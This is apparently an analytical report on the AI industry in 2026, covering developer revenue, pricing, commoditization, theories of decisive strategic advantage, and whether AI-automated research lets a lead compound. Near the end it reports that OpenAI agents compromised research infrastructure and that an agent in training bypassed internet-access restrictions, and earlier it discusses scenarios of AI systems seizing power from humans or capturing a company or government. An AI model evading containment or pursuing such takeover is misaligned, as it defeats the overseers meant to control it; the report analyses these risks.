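| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | OpenAI |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | OpenAI, except for 23 days under Google |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | OpenAI |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | OpenAI until June 9, then Anthropic |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Anthropic until September 3, then OpenAI |

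Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than eightfold from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, although the company led the index for only the last 22 days of that period. Growth then slowed in the quarter when the company led most of the time.

This is probably because customers pay for particular kinds of work, while the ECI measures general capability. Much of Anthropic's growth came from programming. Its coding tool, Claude Code, launched in mid-2025 and had a revenue run rate of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI in September, Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering.

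In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Thezvi blames Anthropic's slow third quarter partly on weaker models. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the company's data retention rules for Fable put some customers off. If that is right, Anthropic's growth depends heavily on how customers receive each new model. Thezvi expected Opus 5.5, released in late September, to speed up growth again, but Anthropic has not yet reported fourth-quarter results. But the models may have had little to do with the slowdown. Some observers blame seasonal effects, and a shortage of computing power could have limited sales.

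Anthropic has so far kept its customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The number of customers who brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. But customers who spend more with Anthropic could still be sending a growing share of their work to other developers. Anthropic also depends on a few very large buyers. The investment research firm Sacra reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

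Anthropic's margins give less reason to think its advantage will last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. That loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding these charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Anthropic attributes this mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

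Price cuts mattered too. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same costs and $600 million more revenue, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent, so price cuts could account for roughly three of the four points it lost. This is an upper estimate, because lower prices probably brought in some extra sales.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it earns from serving customers, leaving aside the cost of developing its models. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies for investors, named this gross margin as one of the main unknowns. The filing doesn't reveal it, because the computing costs Anthropic reports include work other than serving customers. Those costs came to $18.8 billion over nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones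 a septiembre*, or 57 percent of revenue. Revenue is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon, including the part those companies keep, as Futurum Group explains.

### Open models take the volume and Claude takes the money

By mid-2026 many firms were looking for cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching was "existential and, frankly, escalating." DoorDash had already moved lower-level work to Kimi K2.6.

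On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Because Anthropic handled less than half of the text, its customers paid on average at least about twice as much as users of open models for the same amount of text.

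Closed models may also have processed more text on Vercel in August than in April, even though their share fell from 87 percent to just under half. This would be true if the total amount of text doubled, for example.

OpenRouter, a similar service, publishes usage data, and Chinese models have at times processed a large share of its text. Commentators often cite this as evidence of the models' popularity, but the data cover only requests sent through OpenRouter. They exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through a cloud provider, which understates the use of American closed models. They also exclude anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, which understates the use of open-weight models. And people who use a service built for switching between models are probably more willing than most to switch. The data are therefore better evidence of what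 price-conscious developers choose than of market share.

Replacing a closed model with Kimi K3 can save a lot of money, but how much depends on the closed model. Bloomberg Businessweek had Claude Fable 5 and K3 each build the same website, which cost $48.99 with Fable 5 and $11.91 with K3, though this was a single task. In Artificial Analysis' tests, K3 cost only about 10 percent less per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

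The $37 difference may also matter less to a business than the quality of the result. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, Fable 5 is cheaper whenever it saves more than 22 minutes of corrections. A company that needs thousands of simple pages, which either model can build without mistakes, doesn't have this reason to pay more.

### Why spending can rise while prices collapse

Customers pay a premium for abilities that few models have, and the premium disappears as more models acquire them. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to the investment research company Morningstar, as reported by TechCentral.ie. The price therefore halved roughly every four months.

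Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If prices for its level of performance follow Morningstar's trend, customers will be able to buy an equally good model for about $15 after six months and $6 after a year. Anthropic would then have to match those prices, lose customers or release a better model, for which it could charge a premium again.

TechCentral.ie reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers may not have left without the new models, since many would have moved to the latest Claude simply because Anthropic recommended it. Still, Anthropic now earns little from older models and has to replace most of what it sells about twice a year, while a drug company with a patent can sell the same product for years.

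The premium on the newest models is also under pressure. Fable 5.2 is 20 percent cheaper than Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens in the summer. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Customers may still pay more in total if a newer model uses more tokens on a difficult task.

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 percent price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset such a cut. But even if total spending grew, the leader's revenue could fall if most of the extra usage went to cheap models.

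### What the followers earn

Z.ai, which developed the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about 44 times as much that year. In 2024 it was about $390 million, based on the growth rate Mint reports. Z.ai is therefore more than a year behind Anthropic in revenue, although the best open-weight models are only months behind in capability.

Part of the reason is that Z.ai gives away the weights of its best models. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to them, so hosting companies compete on price and Z.ai doesn't receive their revenue. Z.ai's own revenue is therefore a poor measure of how many people use its models, and heavy use of an open-weight model doesn't mean that its developer can pay for the next one.

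Chinese developers have started to keep more of the income from their models. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 limits resale by cloud companies, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. If other developers do the same, customers will have fewer cheap alternatives, and the leaders will be able to keep their prices high more easily.

Alibaba, Google and Meta can fund their models from their other businesses, so they depend less on selling AI than Z.ai and Moonshot do. They can sell AI at a loss for years to win customers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to raise its prices even when its model is better.

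### Will models become a commodity?

A product is a commodity when buyers see little difference between sellers and choose mainly by price. Anthropic warns in its filing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow," TechCentral.ie reports. If several models can do a customer's work equally well and switching is easy, each seller has to lower its price until it barely covers the cost of running the model, and none earns back what it spent on research and training.

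This has largely happened to older capabilities, as Morningstar's price series shows. It is less likely at the frontier as long as new models can do valuable work that older ones can't. Even equally good closed models could stay expensive if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all avoided a price war. Open-weight models make it harder to keep prices high, because the three companies can't control what others charge to run them.

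A leader might still keep its customers if switching were difficult. Harrison Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says that Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. The evidence that it has done so is limited. Financial Express reports that more than half of Anthropic's large customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. A company that has trained its staff on Claude Code and connected Claude to its internal systems would have more to redo if it switched than one that only sends text to a model.

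But customers can leave gradually, keeping Claude for difficult work and sending routine requests to a cheaper model. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on monthly usage rather than long-term contracts, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*, so they can do this without breaking an agreement.

Anthropic has less control than some rivals over how its products reach customers. It sells partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer their own models. Anthropic warns that they could give those models better prices and more prominent placement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google may win a customer without ever having the best model if its model is nearly as good and already part of software the customer uses.

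Computing power is probably a stronger source of advantage, because a developer can't serve customers without it, as DeepSeek found with V4 Pro. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It says its long-term contracts are much cheaper than the short-term ones that hurt its third-quarter results. A rival that matched Claude but hadn't reserved enough capacity would struggle to win many of Claude's customers.

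Anthropic also depends on its competitors for capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a rival and have been unwilling to provide all it wants, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

Investors are betting the advantage will last. At its opening share price on November 19, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 30 times what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. But the share price fell from $111.50 to about $99 during the day, and one analyst thought some buyers simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

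The computing contracts that could protect Anthropic's position also make it more vulnerable if customers leave. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile, while annual revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $68 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares, so it can cover a bad year. In the longer term, it needs much higher revenue to pay for its contracts, even if rivals match its next models within months.

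## How long a lead would a decisive strategic advantage need?

The lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI improves while the lead lasts. If capability doubles every four months, a company four months ahead of its closest rival has a model twice as capable. If research at that company became ten times faster, the same four months could make its model a thousand times as capable as the rival's. Bostrom and his critics disagree mainly about whether one project could achieve such acceleration first and keep it from others.

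### Takeoff and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between competitors. In a fast takeoff, lasting hours to weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before another started. In a slow one, lasting many years or decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if the takeoff lasts months or a few years.

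To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
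| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Their median is 20 months. Other companies took a median of three and a half months to match OpenAI's records on the ECI, so the lags between AI developers are at the short end of the historical range.

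These lags depend on which milestone is used. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with a Soviet test in 1955, the first in which fusion supplied most of the energy. Counting to the simpler bomb of 1953 would cut the lag to less than a year. For intercontinental missiles, the milestone even determines which country was ahead. The United States deployed them first, but the Soviet Union was first to test one successfully, in August 1957, according to *Are you really in a race?*. By November, an American government report was warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, which turned out not to exist.

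Secret leads can also go unnoticed for years. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the academics who published them in 1976 and 1978 believed they were first.

Bostrom's comparison needs a correction if the takeoff speeds up as it goes. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. It needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The follower starts six months late:

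| Stage | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

Both projects are in the takeoff from month 6 to month 12, but the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Any lead longer than three months would let the leader finish before the follower's explosive stage begins, so the lead has to be compared with the length of that last, fastest stage, not the whole takeoff.

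*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. A rival three and a half months behind would be in the same transition as the leader for most of those four years. But if the final stage took only two months, the leader would complete it before the rival began it.

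### What a lead is worth

A simple formula gives the leader's advantage in capability:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

where L is the time gap and d is the time in which capability doubles. With a doubling time of four months, which is also AISI's April 2026 estimate for cyber capabilities, a four-month lead is worth a factor of 2 and an eight-month lead a factor of 4. At that pace, a thousandfold advantage would take a lead of 40 months.

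Now suppose research runs ten times faster once a developer's AI passes some threshold, perhaps because the AI can do most of the research itself. The leader reaches the threshold four months before the follower. The table shows progress in months at the old pace, with the threshold at zero.

| Months since the leader crossed | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
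| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | 31 | 215 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1,024 |

After month 4 the follower also works ten times faster, and the ratio stays at 1,024. The follower is still four months behind, because in four months it will be where the leader is now. The lag in months never changes, even though the leader's advantage grows from twofold to a thousandfold.

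The calculation assumes that nothing leaks. If the follower stole the leader's weights at the end of month 2, it would make up 22 months of progress at once. The calculation also assumes that the leader has enough computing power to do research ten times faster. Suppose that a research project spends half its time on experiments that have to wait for chips, and that AI speeds up only the other half. The project then takes 55 percent as long, so research runs 1.8 times faster instead of ten times, and the four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 3.5.

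The last assumption is that progress doesn't run out. If methods stopped improving after 20 months' worth of progress past the threshold, the leader would reach that limit in month 2 and the follower in month 6. The leader would have four months to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

Without such limits, continuous acceleration can produce larger gaps than a single jump. Bostrom sketches a system whose improvements make further improvements easier. After the crossover, its capability doubles in seven and a half months and reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18. A follower four months behind on the same curve would have grown only sixfold by then and trail by a factor of about 170. A follower one month behind would still trail by a factor of about 40. Bostrom offers this curve as an illustration, and it can't continue for long because it heads toward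 infinite capability in month 18.

### Would one project ever outrun everyone else?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a fast takeoff. They considered an imaginary firm called UberTool, which improves its own tools until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that it would take an invention on the scale of animal or human brains.

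Hanson thinks such inventions are very unlikely because intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and a system good at most tasks needs thousands of well-made parts. A small project would have to improve nearly all of them faster than the rest of the world combined. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives his evidence from research on innovation, which is that most progress comes from many small steps and large ones are rare.

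General-purpose models are evidence against part of this argument, since a single new model can be better at programming, mathematics and office work at once. The leading companies also aren't small projects anymore. OpenAI alone has an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power. But the evidence so far supports Hanson on the size of steps, since the median new leader on the ECI beat the previous best score by only about two points.

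Hanson also argues that three things are each rare: large jumps, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader of *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI that can improve itself would also produce fast progress. If so, all three are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent.

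*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the argument for gradual progress from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than the technology for copying brains.

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the best one, so someone will build it first. This AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power as the best one would. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but no company would find all its rivals unprepared. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that commercial developers would probably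 license their AI for many uses during a slow takeoff, and that competitors would have time to catch up.

A gradual takeoff doesn't by itself reduce the final gap. If every project speeds up only as its own AI improves, a lead of L months equals the progress the leader made in the last L months. Once the leader works ten times faster, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace, whether the acceleration came overnight or over several years. A gradual takeoff gives followers more warning, but to keep up in capability they also need access to the leader's methods, models or money.

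Christiano expects trade to provide this access. Companies sell their innovations to one another, and one that refuses to sell has less money for research and computing power, so it will fall behind unless it is already a large part of the world economy.

### Can a short lead be enough in a slow takeoff?

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff but argued that one project could still get a decisive lead. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates and corrects the argument. He suggests that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. The lower figure, about three and a half months, is roughly OpenAI's typical lead on the ECI.

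The 30-year figure is uncertain. American troops in Afghanistan fought opponents whose heavier weapons came largely from a war that ended in 1989, yet the United States failed to keep its allies in power. Better weapons can win battles without securing lasting control of a country, let alone the world.

Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his argument, which had assumed that a project with a three-year lead could hold it for a few years if it kept its ideas secret. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares the projects to two cars speeding up on a highway ramp. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little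 and the gap in seconds shrinks.

Suppose that, in the tenfold example, nine-tenths of all progress is public and both companies can use it. The follower then reaches the threshold after 13 days instead of four months. The leader's remaining lead equals 4.4 months of progress at the old pace, or a factor of 2.1, compared with 1,024 when neither company shared anything. Whether followers benefit from the leader's acceleration therefore matters far more than whether the original lead was four months or eight.

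Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if one corporation does about 30 percent of the strategically important research. In the same example, suppose the leader keeps its 30 percent secret but uses the 70 percent that everyone else publishes. At ten times the old pace, it gains three months of progress on its rivals every month. Starting four months ahead, it would be 40 months ahead after a year, again a thousandfold advantage. With a 10 percent share, it would be 16 months ahead, a sixteenfold advantage. These factors are upper estimates because the calculation assumes that rivals never rediscover the secret ideas.

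A company would also have to pay for its secrecy. Kokotajlo argued that investors or a parent company could fund it for several years, while Christiano doubted that their money would keep pace with a rapidly growing economy. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a company could afford secrecy for a short time. Even before it sold shares, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover the next year's computing payments.

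A leader can keep selling older models, or access to new ones, without publishing how it made them. But access still helps followers, who can use the models in their own research and train their own models on the outputs, so a developer that wanted a decisive lead would have reason to keep its best research model for itself.

### From capability to power

A model that is a thousand times as capable on a scale of this kind doesn't make its owner a thousand times as powerful. The owner must first keep control of the model and have enough chips to run many copies. It must then turn their work into money, weapons or political influence, overcome the defenses of other countries, and stop rivals from building an equivalent model. Failure at any of these steps could leave the owner without a decisive advantage, even if the model is a very good product.

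*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* outlines an economic and a military route to a decisive strategic advantage. If AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend on how many copies of its models it could run, much as it depends on labor today. A better model would therefore give less power to a country with few chips than to one with many. The military route relies on weapons such as drone swarms and cyberattacks powerful enough to decide a war.

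In a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano suggested that a project would need enormous growth to gain a decisive strategic advantage by economic means. A project with a billion-dollar budget would have only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. After a 1,000-fold rise, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies have since grown enormously. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would need to grow only about 150-fold to reach the $10 trillion implied by Christiano's larger example.

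Another participant replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can gain control of armies or steal what others produce. The discussion's main historical example was the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where Cortés and Pizarro each arrived with only a few hundred men. They also had local allies, and European diseases killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but not that it can do so with technology alone.

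Nuclear deterrence is probably the hardest obstacle to a quick military victory. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years to overcome a rival's nuclear forces, which would involve tasks such as finding submarines and disrupting early-warning systems. This is one blogger's estimate, but much of the work is physical and wouldn't speed up as much as software research. A rival four months behind would have the same AI long before the two years were over, so the leader would need a quicker way to win, such as disabling the rival's AI project.

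In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares the situation to the start of the atomic age. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing China depends on this claim, and that the claim needs its own defense.

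The atomic bomb is a mixed precedent. The United States first tested one on July 16, 1945, and no other country did until August 29, 1949. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and that two years probably wouldn't. But the United States had few bombs at first, and destroying several Soviet cities might not have forced a surrender, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany.

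The United States also chose not to try to dominate the world. The mathematician John von Neumann recommended a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. Instead, the American government proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, but Stalin rejected the proposal. So even a lead of 49 months, more than ten times today's typical lead in AI, did not produce world domination.

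### What rivals could do in the meantime

Rivals would have strong reasons to act before the leader finished, and theft might be the quickest response. Ord (2022) describes the dramatic success of Soviet spying on the American and British bomb programs. The Soviet Union still needed four years to catch up, because it had to produce the uranium and plutonium as well as learn the design. A rival that stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

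A country that couldn't steal the model could try to sabotage it. Under a proposed form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), states would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed close to dominance. This works only if they notice such a project early enough to respond. A takeoff of several years would give them time to do so, but one that took weeks inside a single company might not.

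Followers could also form a coalition and share their research. If the second- to tenth-ranked companies pooled their computing power, they might have far more than the leader. But the more people a coalition included, the easier it would be for the leader to learn its secrets, as Kokotajlo argued against Christiano. He thought a few coalitions of similar strength were more likely than one uniting everyone against the leader.

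Governments could also take over the leading company. Bostrom expects them to do so if they believe superintelligence is close. The lead would then belong to a state with an army and the power to tax, which would remove several of the obstacles a company faces. Christiano, who doubts that a company could gain a decisive advantage, agrees that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replies that a company, or an AI that had already taken control of it, could capture the government through lobbying and political activism without fighting it.

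### A developer's advantage or an AI's?

A company with the advantage would still depend on employees who might refuse orders, leak secrets or move to a rival. Its leaders might hesitate to risk everything for world domination or object to it morally. Bostrom argues that an AI system acting on its own goals might have none of these constraints. Its parts could all work toward the same goal, and none would quit. An advantage that a cautious company would leave unused, as the United States did with the advantage the bomb gave it, might therefore be more dangerous if an AI held it.

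Close competition also protects less against this danger. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stay within four months of one another, none can easily overpower the others. But any of them could still lose control of its own model, and pressure to release quickly could leave each with less time for safety tests.

The number of AI systems in use is a poor guide to how widely power is spread. A million copies of one model have the same weights, so they may share the same goals and hidden flaws, even if thousands of companies run them. If a flaw leads one copy to act against its users in some situation, it could lead the others to do the same. Models trained separately by different developers are less likely to fail together. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as an advantage of having many AI developers, because a failure in one AI is then less likely to be catastrophic.

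The models are only partly independent, since developers use much of the same public text and some train on their rivals' outputs. Even models with different goals might cooperate against people if each expected to gain from it. In a discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and take power from humans, which would not require any of them to have a lead over the others.

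## Has any lead begun to compound or bought its holder time?

A lead compounds when the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, so that each model helps it build a better one before rivals can. By the end of 2026, AI was doing much more of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company had pulled away from its closest rivals. Both also slowed parts of their work for safety reasons, which gives a first indication of how cautious a leader can be without losing its lead.

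### Signs of compounding in the scores

If a lead were compounding, the frontier would rise faster than its earlier trend, the leader's score would pull further ahead of its closest rival's, and first place would change hands less often. The time gap is a less reliable sign, because it can stay the same while the difference in capability grows.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of an acceleration. The ECI has curved upward once, in early 2024 according to one Epoch AI analysis and in September 2024 according to another, but AI agents did little research at either time. Even at the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The record-setting models of June and September 2026 scored less than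 a point above the ECI's trend since September 2024.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claims that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. The scores through September don't show this speedup. But a model released in September was probably in development well before the summer, so a summer speedup might not appear in the scores until late 2026 or 2027.

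The leader's margin over its closest rival hasn't grown either. GPT-4 led the ECI by more than 5 points for almost a year, while GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 by 2 points. In Arena's blind votes, four American companies were within 25 Elo points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. Voters may not notice differences that matter in difficult research, so these votes are weaker evidence than the ECI.

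Closed models as a group moved further ahead of open-weight ones, and the gap on Arena grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026. But the gap reopened in 2025, before OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily, and it doesn't show that any one company is pulling ahead of the others.

First place also changes hands as often as ever. In September, Alberto thought it would be hard for anyone else to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). By the end of October, Google was first on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic replaced it within two weeks.

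### Evidence from inside the companies

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. Measuring the speedup takes data from inside the companies, and nearly all of that data is self-reported.

Anthropic's index of research automation has the steepest trend. The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads," under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

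Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26 percent would otherwise have taken 26 percent of a project's time, and Claude does it instantly. The project still takes 74 percent as long, so this work alone makes research at most 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

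In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices.

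eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI also had much more computing power to run them on. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

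Skeptics see little more than better programming tools. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) treats performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own data show agents' success rate on its researchers' tasks rising between January and July, although an AI system judged which attempts succeeded.

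In an outside estimate from November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. That is compatible with Anthropic's own report of no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, since METR's figure is just short of a doubling. The figure is harder to reconcile with the steady ECI trend, unless progress without AI has slowed because improvements are getting harder to find.

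Some researchers inside and outside the companies expect AI to automate much more research soon. A September paper by more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026). The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki separately called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

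### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whether AI research can keep accelerating through AI alone depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three effects:

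return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they estimate that making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more ECI point makes research more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

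From engineers' reported productivity gains, the paper estimates that the actual effect has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. With AI's help, one extra ECI point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, which would lead to 0.35 of another, and so on. The gains would shrink each time and total about 2.4 points, including the first. At 15 percent, each point would lead to another whole point, and the gains would never shrink.

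These inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. In one estimate cited in the paper, methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so a self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. But training compute is also growing four- to fivefold a year, so with methods improving that fast, the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14. Reducing the formula's last term to match the measured pace raises the threshold back to about 13 percent.

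The 9 percent figure is even less certain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and writing code faster doesn't speed up a team that is waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

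Such an acceleration could still be narrow or brief. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making existing software run more efficiently. If a program runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then slow unless AI also got better at harder parts of research.

Faster research at every leading company would not make one company's lead compound. OpenAI and Anthropic both use strong coding agents, so both get much of the benefit. The leader gains ground only if its internal models are much better for research than its rivals', or if it can run many more copies of them.

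### What the pauses cost

Both companies interrupted parts of their work in 2026. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used to train models and suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a second, broader pause, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

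Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training during the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). At the end of November, Amodei announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling it a precaution and not a response to an incident.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
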